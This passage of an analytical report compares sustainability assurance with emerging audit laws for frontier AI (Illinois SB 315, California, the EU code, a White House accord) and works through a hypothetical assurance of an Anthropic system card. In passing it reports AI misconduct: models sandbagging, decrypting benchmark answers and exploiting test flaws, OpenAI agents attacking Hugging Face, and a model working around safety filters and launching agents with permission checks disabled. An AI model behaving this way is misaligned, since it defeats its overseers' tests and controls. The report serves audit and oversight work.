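After signing, the assurer has no duty to keep checking the plan, although it may have to act if it learns of something that would have changed its report. The next year's assurer has more facts, such as whether the board approved the furnace. With interim targets, investors wouldn't have to wait until 2031 to learn that the plan was failing. If the glass maker had also promised to emit no more than 80,000 tonnes in 2028, an assurer in 2029 could compare that promise with measured emissions.

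### Checking a materiality assessment

A double materiality assessment also rests on judgement, but about what matters now as well as what may matter later. If the cement maker that draws water from a river farmers need decides not to report on water, an assurer could ask three different questions about that decision.

| Question | Main evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company do what it describes? | Minutes, interview notes, scoring sheets | The process may be poor |
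| Was the process suitable, and did it comply with the ESRS? | The same records, compared with the requirements | The company may have made a bad judgement within a sound process |
| Did the company leave out something material? | Complaints, permits, local data, other companies' reports | Competent people may disagree about a close case |

Suppose the company scores each impact from 1 to 5 for severity and for likelihood, multiplies the two scores, and reports anything that reaches 12. It gives the harm to the farmers a 3 on both, so water scores 9 and the company leaves it out of the report.

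The assurer can check the process the company used to judge materiality. It can check that the company used the same scales for every topic, that it consulted the people it claims to have consulted, and when it set the materiality threshold. If someone raised the threshold from 9 to 12 after seeing the scores, the assurer would have good reason to suspect bias.

Now suppose the company did everything properly, but an assurer with experience of water disputes would have scored the likelihood 4 instead of 3. Water would then score 12 and belong in the report. Whether readers learn about the farmers depends on one point, and the company's 3 may be just as defensible as the assurer's 4. The 3 becomes much harder to defend if the assurer finds letters from the farmers saying their wells run dry every August.

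An assurer can therefore show that some materiality decisions are wrong, but it can't show that a close one is right.

ISSA 5000 covers both process and outcome to some extent. The assurer must understand how the company decides what to report and evaluate whether its information system, which normally includes that process, properly supports the report. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants text suggests looking at whether the company identified the people who use or have a stake in the report, applied the criteria properly, and filtered the results for what was material. Following the process does not excuse a company that leaves out something material.

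What counts as an error in the company's description of its process depends on what the assurer agreed to check. The engagement may cover only whether the description is accurate, or also whether the process was suitable and worked throughout the year. This helps explain how Dutch assurers could word their conclusions on the same part of the CSRD differently.

Companies sometimes support their decisions about what to report by comparing them with those of their competitors. At the April 2026 forum organised by Accountancy Europe and the large audit networks, participants accepted this as a secondary check but not as a substitute for the company's own judgement. If a cement maker doesn't report on water but all its competitors do, the assurer should ask why. If none of them reports on water, it may be because they all operate where water isn't scarce or because they copied each other.

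Many participants also described the second year as a "roll forward", in which companies kept their first-year judgements instead of reopening them. This is sensible if little has changed, but an assurer that accepted a doubtful decision in the first year may find it awkward to challenge the same decision in the second.

### The second year and anticipated financial effects

Forecasts and other estimates took up "an important share" of assurance work in the second year of CSRD reporting, according to Accountancy Europe's account of a forum, which gives no figure. Assurers spent much of this time on management's assumptions and methods. The account compares this with financial audits, where complex estimates also take a lot of work.

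The forum's sharpest disagreement about forecasts concerned *anticipated financial effects*, which are estimates of how sustainability issues will affect a company's future finances. For example, a company might estimate that flooding will cost it €10 million over the next decade. Some companies considered this information inherently qualitative. They were uncomfortable speculating about the long term and worried about their share price and legal liability.

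Other companies disagreed and considered these estimates very significant, because they could lead a company to write down an asset or set aside money for its transition plan. Some investors also opposed dropping the disclosures, at least for climate, since investors routinely work with scenarios and estimates.

The case for requiring disclosure is stronger for companies that already use such estimates. If a board relies on a flood estimate when deciding whether to move a factory, it is hard to see why investors should be told nothing about it. But forcing a company that has never made an estimate to publish one might produce a number that nobody inside the company believes, which an assurer would then spend time checking.

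The European Commission adopted the revised ESRS in July 2026. Companies must use them from the 2027 financial year and may use them for 2026, according to the text the Commission sent to the Council. The revision makes forecasts easier for companies in several ways.

- Arendt's *Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards* explains that a company need not quantify anticipated financial effects if it lacks the skills, capabilities or resources. It must give a qualitative explanation and identify which lines of its financial statements the effects would touch.
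- Grant Thornton reports that the Commission extended an existing relief from these disclosures by another year, including for the first companies to report. Companies may also reuse climate scenarios that they developed for other purposes.
- Companies may update their estimates as new information becomes available, according to BDO's *EC adopts delegated acts on revised ESRSs and on voluntary standard*.

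The last change brings the ESRS closer to financial accounting, where a company that revises an estimate because of new information is not correcting an error. Suppose a company publishes the €10 million flood estimate in March 2028, a government agency publishes a map showing greater flood risk that June, and the company raises its estimate to €18 million the following year. The original figure was not a misstatement. It probably would have been one if the map had already been available in January 2028 and the company had ignored it.

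The assurer has to tell these cases apart, and the company would prefer to call them all updates. Under ISSA 5000, if a company changes an estimate without new information or circumstances to explain the change, the assurer may need to challenge the assumptions. A dated record of what the company knew when it made each estimate would settle many of these disputes.

The exemption for companies that lack the skills looks harder to police. Most companies left in the CSRD are very large, so an assurer might reasonably doubt that they can't afford a flood estimate. The best evidence against such a claim would be an estimate the company had already prepared for a lender or its own board. Without one, the assurer would have to judge how much skill a company of that size ought to have, and the company can dispute that judgement.

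The Belgian auditors' institute, IBR-IRE, notes that the simplification may delay some information or make it less comparable, particularly information on anticipated financial effects. Two-thirds of the companies in EY's second-year sample had already left out these effects for climate change. Assurers may therefore rarely have to assess such disclosures for a few more years.

The revision also affects materiality assessments. According to BDO, it gives companies more discretion over whether to consider particular geographical contexts. This could matter for the cement maker, whose effect on water looks small across the group but serious on one river. However, Forvis Mazars' *Navigating the revised ESRS* describes more emphasis on fair presentation, which gives an assurer a reason to object if leaving out the river makes the report misleading. It is too early to know which change will matter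 more.

### Safe harbours

A company can be sued over a forecast that turns out to be wrong, and some countries limit this risk with a *safe harbour*. In the United States, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 generally protects listed companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, but not from action by the SEC. The protection applies if the statement carries meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the person suing cannot prove that the company knew it was false.

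Australia has a temporary safe harbour for climate reports. For financial years starting in 2025 to 2027, generally only the regulator can bring civil cases over statements about Scope 3 emissions, scenario analysis and transition plans. The CSRD leaves liability to national law, so two companies in different EU countries may face different liability risks for the same forecast.

Safe harbours and assurance deal with different problems. If the glass maker's board honestly expects to build the furnace and later finds it too expensive, a safe harbour can protect the company from a lawsuit, and the assurer did nothing wrong by accepting the plan. If the board had already rejected the furnace before the company published the plan, the American safe harbour would be much harder to use, because the company knew the statement was false. An assurer that read the board's minutes should have noticed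 the rejection.

Protection from lawsuits probably makes companies more willing to publish forecasts, including candid ones, but it could also make them less careful. Assurance would partly offset this, because an outsider would still ask for the evidence. The American approach also gives companies an incentive to add every warning their lawyers can think of. An assurer could help by checking whether the warnings match the risks the board discussed.

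### Does assurance make forecasts look too reliable?

The best argument for assuring forecasts is that assurers can see information investors can't. Nobody reading the glass maker's public report would know that a power contract ended in 2029, that the furnace would start in October 2030, or that the bank had received a different production forecast. Correcting the report on these points would make the plan more informative even if its chance of success stayed low. A company that expects an assurer to read its board minutes may also drop unsupported promises beforehand.

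Critics can reply that readers see only the assurer's conclusion. One sentence covers both measured electricity use and a guess about technology the company has not chosen, and the warning about the future may be nearly identical at every company. The standard-setters recognise part of this problem. According to explanatory text from the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, a yes-or-no conclusion may not convey the complexities of a sustainability engagement without more context. Assurers may write a longer report with their findings on particular matters, but they are not required to.

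A clean conclusion should raise a reader's confidence in a target somewhat. Suppose 100 companies publish targets. Seventy have serious plans with a 50% chance of success, and 30 have empty plans with a 5% chance. A reader who can't tell them apart should expect about 37% of the targets to succeed. If assurance leads 20 of the companies with empty plans to withdraw their targets, about 44% of the remaining 80 should succeed.

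In this example, assurance justifies an increase of about eight percentage points. An investor who reads "in our opinion" and then puts the chance of meeting the target at 80% has given the forecast too much credibility. Researchers could measure this effect by showing investors the same plan with and without an assurance report and asking how likely the company is to meet its target.

Much of the risk would disappear if companies published a breakdown like the one in the glass maker's table. Readers could then see that only 20,000 of the 50,000 tonnes came from signed contracts and judge the rest for themselves. The assurer's conclusion would support the breakdown, which the assurer can check, and readers would have less reason to treat that conclusion as support for the target.

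## Audit laws and proposals for frontier AI

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, starting in 2028. California has passed two laws about the organisations that might do such work. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice agree to outside testing, and in September 2026 six AI companies promised the White House they would work with external auditors or evaluators. None of these measures specifies limited or reasonable assurance, so readers of the first reports will have to work out how much checking was done.

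### What the Illinois auditor examines

The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual audit as a significant step beyond the earlier laws in California and New York. In those states, developers describe third-party assessment in their own frameworks (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

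The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes the audit on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, under which a developer must:

- publish a safety framework on ten subjects, follow it, and review it every year
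- publish a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments, their results and the part played by outside evaluators
- regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework

A catastrophic risk is, broadly, the risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. Developers must also report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but that duty is in a different section, so the audit covers it only indirectly, through the commitments about incidents in the developer's framework. Even so, the Act lets developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead, but only if that law requires an audit of incident reporting.

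The auditor has two sets of criteria, the Act and the developer's own framework. The Act mostly requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches each subject, so the developer still decides which capabilities count as dangerous and what to do about them. A developer that promises little will pass more easily than one that promises a lot, which gives developers a reason to remove ambitious commitments before 2028. The Act discourages this a little by requiring developers to publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days.

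The ban on misleading statements could also lead the auditor to examine the substance of a developer's claims. If a developer states in a system card that a model is below a dangerous threshold, confirming that it ran the tests may not be enough. The Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so the auditor would probably ask whether the developer had a reasonable basis for its claim, as an assurer would under ISSA 5000.

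### "Substantially complied"

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing financial statements, which offer little guidance on assessing whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations, but the Act defines neither term.

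Suppose a developer commits in its framework to running twelve tests before each release. It finishes eleven, releases the model, and completes the twelfth a week later with a reassuring result. One auditor might report substantial compliance with a minor deviation. Another might decide that the late safety test was of little use because it was meant to inform the release. Both would have followed the Act, which has no equivalent of the carbon market's percentage thresholds.

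The Act also requires a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. This suggests a more thorough review than limited assurance. But an auditor could describe an assessment as detailed after interviewing only a few managers.

Under the assurance standards, the Illinois audit looks more like a direct engagement than an attestation. The auditor assesses the developer's compliance directly, and the developer does not have to sign a statement of compliance for the auditor to check. ISSA 5000, which is written for attestations, would therefore be a poor fit even if it were adapted to AI. A developer could easily fix this by preparing a signed statement of compliance, with a list of exceptions, for the auditor to attest.

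### Independence, secrecy and penalties in Illinois

An Illinois auditor must show that it is competent, including by having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. The Act does not require accreditation, auditor rotation or a waiting period between working for a developer and auditing it.

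The Gujarat experiment suggests that the payment rule is too weak. An AI developer can still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, and there may be only a handful of large developers for auditors to work for.

Developers must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but they may restrict note-taking and copying and make the auditor work on their premises. These restrictions make sense because a stolen model or a leaked description of its weaknesses could do a lot of damage. However, they could also leave the auditor without the records that a second auditor or a supervisor would need to check the work.

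Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report names the people who did the audit, describes their conflicts of interest and explains their methods, which is more than most sustainability assurance reports offer. The developer also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If either office requests access to the report, the developer can still withhold anything the Act allows it to redact, such as trade secrets. In the EU carbon market, by contrast, a plant cannot keep the verifier's report from the authority.

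The penalty for skipping the audit or not following the framework is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue.

Some of these provisions came from late amendments. The radio station Rewind 93.5 reports that legislators clarified the auditor's qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information after Senate Republicans, the emergency management agency, Anthropic and a group called Secure AI raised concerns.

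### California's standards for auditors

California has started with rules for AI auditors rather than developers. By 1 January 2028, its Government Operations Agency must act on the selection and regulation of *independent verification organisations*, bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards. SB 813 does not require developers to hire these organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

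Under an early version of the bill, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. This would have given developers a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. A later version would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for meeting California's legal requirements and one for systems that substantially exceed them, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators removed both the presumption and the commission before the bill passed.

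California's deadline is the day the Illinois audit duty begins. The first Illinois auditors may well start work before California has designated any auditors or identified any standards, much as CSRD assurers started without an EU standard. Once California has designated auditors, an Illinois developer could choose one to show that its auditor is competent, though the Illinois Act does not require this.

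### The EU code and the White House accord

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that may pose systemic risks, in addition to testing the models themselves. The main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or when the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator without success. The developer reports the results to the EU's AI Office.

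The evaluator under the EU code measures the model but does not have to conclude whether the developer's own safety report is correct. The code therefore provides evidence that an assurer could use, but it does not provide assurance.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (President Trump's preferred term for AI) covers companies' controls on their AI models. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed it on 29 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, and have an outsider assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Each also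 agreed to have an independent board committee oversee this work.

Assurers can already check under ISAE 3000 whether a company's internal controls work as intended, but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. For example, a developer might intend its filter to block 90% of requests for help with cyberattacks. If the filter does so, it works as intended, even though a user who sends ten such requests can expect one to get through.

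Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method, though the companies will meet to agree on standards. The auditor clause doesn't commit them to publishing anything.

| | Illinois | California | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from 2028 | Law; system for selecting verifiers due by 2028 | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law | Voluntary |
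| What the outsider examines | The developer's compliance | AI systems and models | Models that may pose systemic risks | The developer's controls |
| Criteria | The Act and the developer's framework | Standards still to come | The code's rules on testing | What the developer intended |
| Level of assurance | Not named | Not yet set | Not applicable to testing | Not named |
| Who may do it | A competent third party without a financial interest | Designated organisations and registered auditors | Qualified independent evaluators | Any independent external auditor or evaluator |
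| Who sees the result | The public, with redactions | Verifiers report annually to the agency and legislature | The AI Office | A committee of the board |

### Four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for expressing how far outsiders can rely on an audit. The group includes people from AI evaluators, universities and think tanks, not all of whom endorse every claim. They want auditors to judge the company as a whole, because an audit can be right about the thing it examined and still mislead people about the company. They describe four ways this can happen:

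- The auditor examines the best-known model, while a riskier one runs inside the company.
- The developer changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the test.
- Each part is safe alone but the combination is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help when other software splits the task into many small steps.
- The public service is secure, but a thief could copy the model from a poorly protected internal system.

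Higher levels rule out more of these errors and depend less on the company's honesty. The team made the cost estimates itself and stresses that they are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, "limited" | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with some safety filters off; some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
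| AAL-2, "moderate" | At least months; some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, "high" | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, power to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
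| AAL-4, "very high" | Continuous; several independent teams, checks on the computer chips, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

The team recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it considered AAL-1 already achievable and AAL-4 infeasible. It expected AAL-2 to become achievable by the middle of the year if companies invested in common methods and ways to protect their secrets. With heavy investment, it thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

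AAL-2 and AAL-3 would also add safeguards for auditor independence and oversight, none of which Illinois requires. At AAL-2, auditors would need accreditation, cooling-off periods and income from more than one client. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to pay them, and an oversight body would receive the unredacted reports.

### How the levels compare with limited and reasonable assurance

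Brundage and colleagues borrow the word "limited" from existing assurance, and the wording of their sample conclusions is consistent with that usage. At AAL-1, the auditor "found no evidence" that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor positively confirms that the company followed its release procedure and that its test results can be reproduced.

AAL-1 resembles limited assurance less in the work performed than in the wording. An AAL-1 auditor does fewer checks, as in limited assurance, but also examines only one system instead of the company. The auditor takes the company's representations largely at face value, whereas an assurer needs other evidence even for a limited conclusion. The team accepts that AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards. On this reading, some AAL-1 engagements would fall short of limited assurance.

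Reasonable assurance is probably between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Financial auditors have to plan for possible fraud by managers, although they often miss it. AAL-2 auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. AAL-3 auditors mostly drop that assumption, but they need years of continuous access, which no financial auditor normally has.

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise in emissions work. AAL-2 auditors would look for *sandbagging*, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. Because of sandbagging, an honest developer can report every score accurately and still understate what the model can do.

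The Illinois audit seems closest to AAL-2, because it covers company-wide compliance and controls and gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. If the cost estimate is roughly right, such an audit would cost about as much as the maximum fine for a first failure to get one. The fine alone is therefore a weak incentive to pay for thorough work, though a developer would also risk harm to its reputation and higher fines for later violations.

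### Compliance reviews

A more modest idea is for an outside party to check only whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The Illinois audit requirement makes part of this compulsory, but a developer could commission a compliance review at any time and design it in several ways.

| Design choice | A light version | A demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One firm | A team that combines auditors with AI safety specialists |
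| Evidence | Documents the developer selects | Internal records, interviews and access to models |
| Result | Complied or did not | A graded finding on each commitment, with reasons |
| Disclosure | A sentence saying that a review took place | A detailed public summary |
| Effect on decisions | Management considers the findings | A serious breach delays the next release |
| Timing | Once a year | Before major releases as well |

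A reviewer who can only pass or fail a framework has to decide whether one late test means the whole framework failed, and a paying client would strongly prefer the answer to be no. Grading each commitment makes it easier to be honest, because the reviewer can report the late test without condemning the rest. It also shows readers which commitments were too vague to check, which a single overall conclusion would leave out.

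Compliance reviews can make staff take a framework more seriously and give the board an independent account of how it works. They also expose secrets to more people and may embarrass the developer. A developer that publishes a review that reports three breaches could look worse than a competitor that never commissioned one, which is a good argument for requiring reviews of all developers.

### Embedded evaluators

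In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let third-party evaluators work inside their companies. Embedded evaluators could watch decisions as they happen instead of reconstructing them from records a year later.

A periodic audit could lag well behind a developer's releases. Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2028 and another every three months. Its auditor examines calendar year 2028 and finishes in March 2029, and the developer publishes the report in April. By then the January 2028 model is 15 months old, and the developer has released at least one model that the audit does not cover. Such a delay matters less for carbon emissions, because last year's emissions don't change after the assurer signs.

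Brundage and colleagues similarly argue for continuous monitoring, summarised as "living assessments, not stale PDFs". They want each conclusion to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when those no longer hold. At AAL-3, auditors would review major training runs and releases as they happen, which comes close to embedding.

An embedded evaluator isn't necessarily an assurer, because they can spend a year in a company's offices and raise useful objections without ever publishing a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. Evaluators who work alongside the people they assess may also come to share their views, which is one reason EU carbon market rules require lead auditors to leave a site after five years. Embedded evaluation and separate audits would work better together. The embedded evaluator could keep an independent record of what the developer knew before each release, and a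 separate auditor could use that record when signing the annual report.

### Which industries AI auditors should copy

Brundage and colleagues draw on assurance in many fields, including food safety, consumer products, aviation and finance, and cite the Gujarat experiment on environmental auditors. They want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. For AAL-4 they turn to arms control, because the audit literature has no well-defined level of assurance for a party that takes every chance to cheat.

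They don't treat these fields as ideals to copy in every respect, and they say the lessons do not solve the problems distinctive to frontier AI. Food testing, for example, rests on a century of research. Unlike ordinary attestation, their proposal would have auditors define their own metrics and criteria instead of only validating the ones a company has picked. This would address the problem of companies choosing undemanding frameworks, but two auditors could then reach different results because they chose different criteria, which suitable criteria are meant to prevent. The accreditation programme they propose could reduce this problem if it set the criteria for all auditors.

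The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audit with those under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and South Carolina's design code. Those audits may be closer precedents for auditing legal compliance, but sustainability assurance providers have more experience with company forecasts.

Politicians and companies mostly object to compulsory auditing or its terms, not to modeling it on sustainability assurance. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Trump thinks AI firms should police themselves. Concerns about who is qualified to audit and how to protect secrets shaped the Illinois amendments, and any model of auditing would have to address them.

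### Outside checks so far

No developer has yet had to undergo the Illinois audit. Brundage and colleagues place some recent outside assessments of AI systems at AAL-1, the level that provides relatively little information about the company as a whole.

METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows some of the practical problems. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. METR investigated this one event and did not audit OpenAI's compliance with its safety framework. For the investigation, METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

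At OpenAI's prices, the computing alone therefore cost about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire AAL-1 engagement to cost. The developer's model may be the best tool available, but because it comes from the company being audited, an auditor would want to test it against a rival's model before relying on what it finds or fails to find. The Illinois Act prohibits financial interests between auditor and developer but does not specify whether free credits count. They might be a form of payment, which the Act allows if it does not depend on the audit's result.

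## A worked assurance engagement on a frontier AI safety report

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 with a system card that describes its tests of the model and the risks it found. The engagement below applies the sustainability assurance procedure to four statements about the model. It is the author's own exercise, and neither Anthropic nor any assurer took part.

Suppose Anthropic signs the four statements and gives the assurer its unredacted internal records. The users are customers, regulators and members of the public. The main criteria come from Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets Californian and EU rules.

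| Kind of statement | Anthropic's statement | Criteria available | Attainable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past fact | Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | The benchmark's rules and Anthropic's description of the test | Reasonable |
| Process | Anthropic assessed the model's risks as its two frameworks outline | The versions of the frameworks in force at the time | Reasonable, for steps the frameworks define clearly |
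| Judgement | The model lacks the capabilities that would help develop novel chemical or biological weapons | A threshold that Anthropic describes in words | Limited, on whether Anthropic had a reasonable basis |
| Forecast | The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Anthropic's own definitions and argument | None on the rating; limited on the reasoning and its disclosure |

*Misalignment* here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

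### The benchmark score

Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests how well AI agents do coding tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, according to Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model*. To check Anthropic's 66.4%, an assurer would ask for the logs of every run, the settings, the exact model version and a list of any runs that Anthropic discarded. It would then repeat some of the tasks.

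The repeat would not match exactly, because a model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. If the benchmark had 200 tasks, a gap of three or four points between two runs could easily be chance. The criteria therefore need a tolerance, like the one carbon market rules allow for fuel meters.

The comparison with Astra would be harder to check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its previous models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, states that the company generally takes rivals' scores from their own publications or public leaderboards. Anthropic's assurer could confirm that the company had copied such a figure correctly, but not that OpenAI had run the test properly.

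A correct score can also give the wrong impression of what a model can do. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which an earlier model, tested on finding obscure information online, recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released that November, exploited flaws in a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task after peralice raised the target score. METR's (2026) test result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated certain runs.

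An assurer can deal with this by requiring the company to disclose how it counts shortcuts, then reading a sample of the logs to check that it followed that rule. The assurer can give reasonable assurance on the 66.4% because the rules, the records and the model all still exist.

### The threshold procedure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the company tested the model's overall risk in several areas, as its two frameworks outline. The assurer would turn the frameworks into a list of steps and look for a dated record of each. It would also check who made the threshold decision and whether the evaluators tested the version that Anthropic released. It could confirm the version by comparing digital fingerprints of the tested and released files.

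Anthropic also says outside testers' findings contribute to its risk determinations and launch decisions. The assurer could therefore look for minutes or messages showing that the decision-makers read those findings before release.

The criteria also change. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, by the commentator thezvi, an earlier revision had already narrowed the weapons threshold from models that could significantly help threat actors to only those that can "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". Anthropic's policy describes this change as a revision, but one of its system cards describes it as a clarification.

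An assurer could not object to the narrower threshold, because the company sets its own policy. But the assurer could treat the word "clarification" as a misstatement if it obscured a weaker commitment. The assurer would need earlier versions of the policy to notice this.

### The finding on novel weapons

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel ones. Its reason is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the CB-2 threshold.

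The assurer would therefore also have to examine the Mythos 5.1 decision, which Anthropic says it holds "with some uncertainty". That decision drew on exercises run by people and on automated tests, such as designing RNA sequences. The assurer would want the graders' original marks, an explanation of how Anthropic chose the graders, and evidence that the model had enough time and computing power to show what it could do. The assurer could also ask its own biologists to mark a sample of the answers without seeing the original marks.

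The assurer would then have to decide what result would have crossed the threshold. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 8.4 working days to reproduce the work without Opus 5.5. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the next model in the Mythos line, the estimate was 15 days, although no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes these figures and agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold, but asks what higher number would have crossed it.

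Without an answer, two competent assurers could reach opposite conclusions from the same 15 days. "Functionally substitute for scarce human expertise" is probably not a suitable criterion on its own, even for limited assurance.

Anthropic could instead state that it had a reasonable basis for its decision, used the same methods as for Mythos 5.1, and disclosed the main evidence on both sides. An assurer could check these claims. Limited assurance is the realistic level because repeating the expert exercises would take a long time, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only three weeks after Mythos 5.1.

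Comparing each model only with its predecessor can miss a large cumulative increase in capability. Ten successive increases of 5%, for example, compound to 63% (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63). The assurer should therefore also compare a new model with the last model that Anthropic assessed from scratch.

### The "low" rating

Anthropic took the misalignment rating from its August risk report, where it argues for the rating with eight main claims. For example, it considers its models "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If they do, it considers catastrophic harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

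An assurer would first ask what range of probabilities "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" each cover, and over what period. One reader might take them to mean 2% and 70%, and another 10% and 55%.

**first reader: 2% × 30% = 0.6%**

**second reader: 10% × 45% = 4.5%**

These are the chances that such misalignment exists and the safeguards would not stop it. The second reader's estimate is more than seven times the first's, although both use the words in ordinary ways.

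The assurer can test much of the evidence behind the claims. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters, or starting other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The assurer could find out what share of internal use Anthropic monitors, and plant fake incidents to see how many the monitoring catches. The assurer could give little weight to Claude's review of the risk assessment, also in the August report, because it is closer to management's written confirmation than to independent evidence.

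In August, Anthropic changed the rating from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. The change suggests that Anthropic revises the rating in response to evidence. The assurer should still ask what evidence would change it again, and preferably get the answer in writing before another incident occurs.

METR has already done similar work, reviewing several of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of its models sabotaging people's work was "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR saw an unredacted version of the report and also reviewed Anthropic's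 planned redactions.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's February 2026 claim that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. This is close to a modified conclusion on a forecast, whereas assurers of the first CSRD statements modified hardly any conclusions.

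METR reached this finding by checking whether the evidence supported the company's claim, which did not require predicting a catastrophe. An assurer could do the same for Opus 5.5, as it would for the glass maker's emissions plan. But it could give assurance on the word "low" only if Anthropic defined it precisely enough for different assurers to apply it consistently.

### A draft conclusion

A single limited-assurance conclusion could cover all four statements, although the first two could bear a stronger one.

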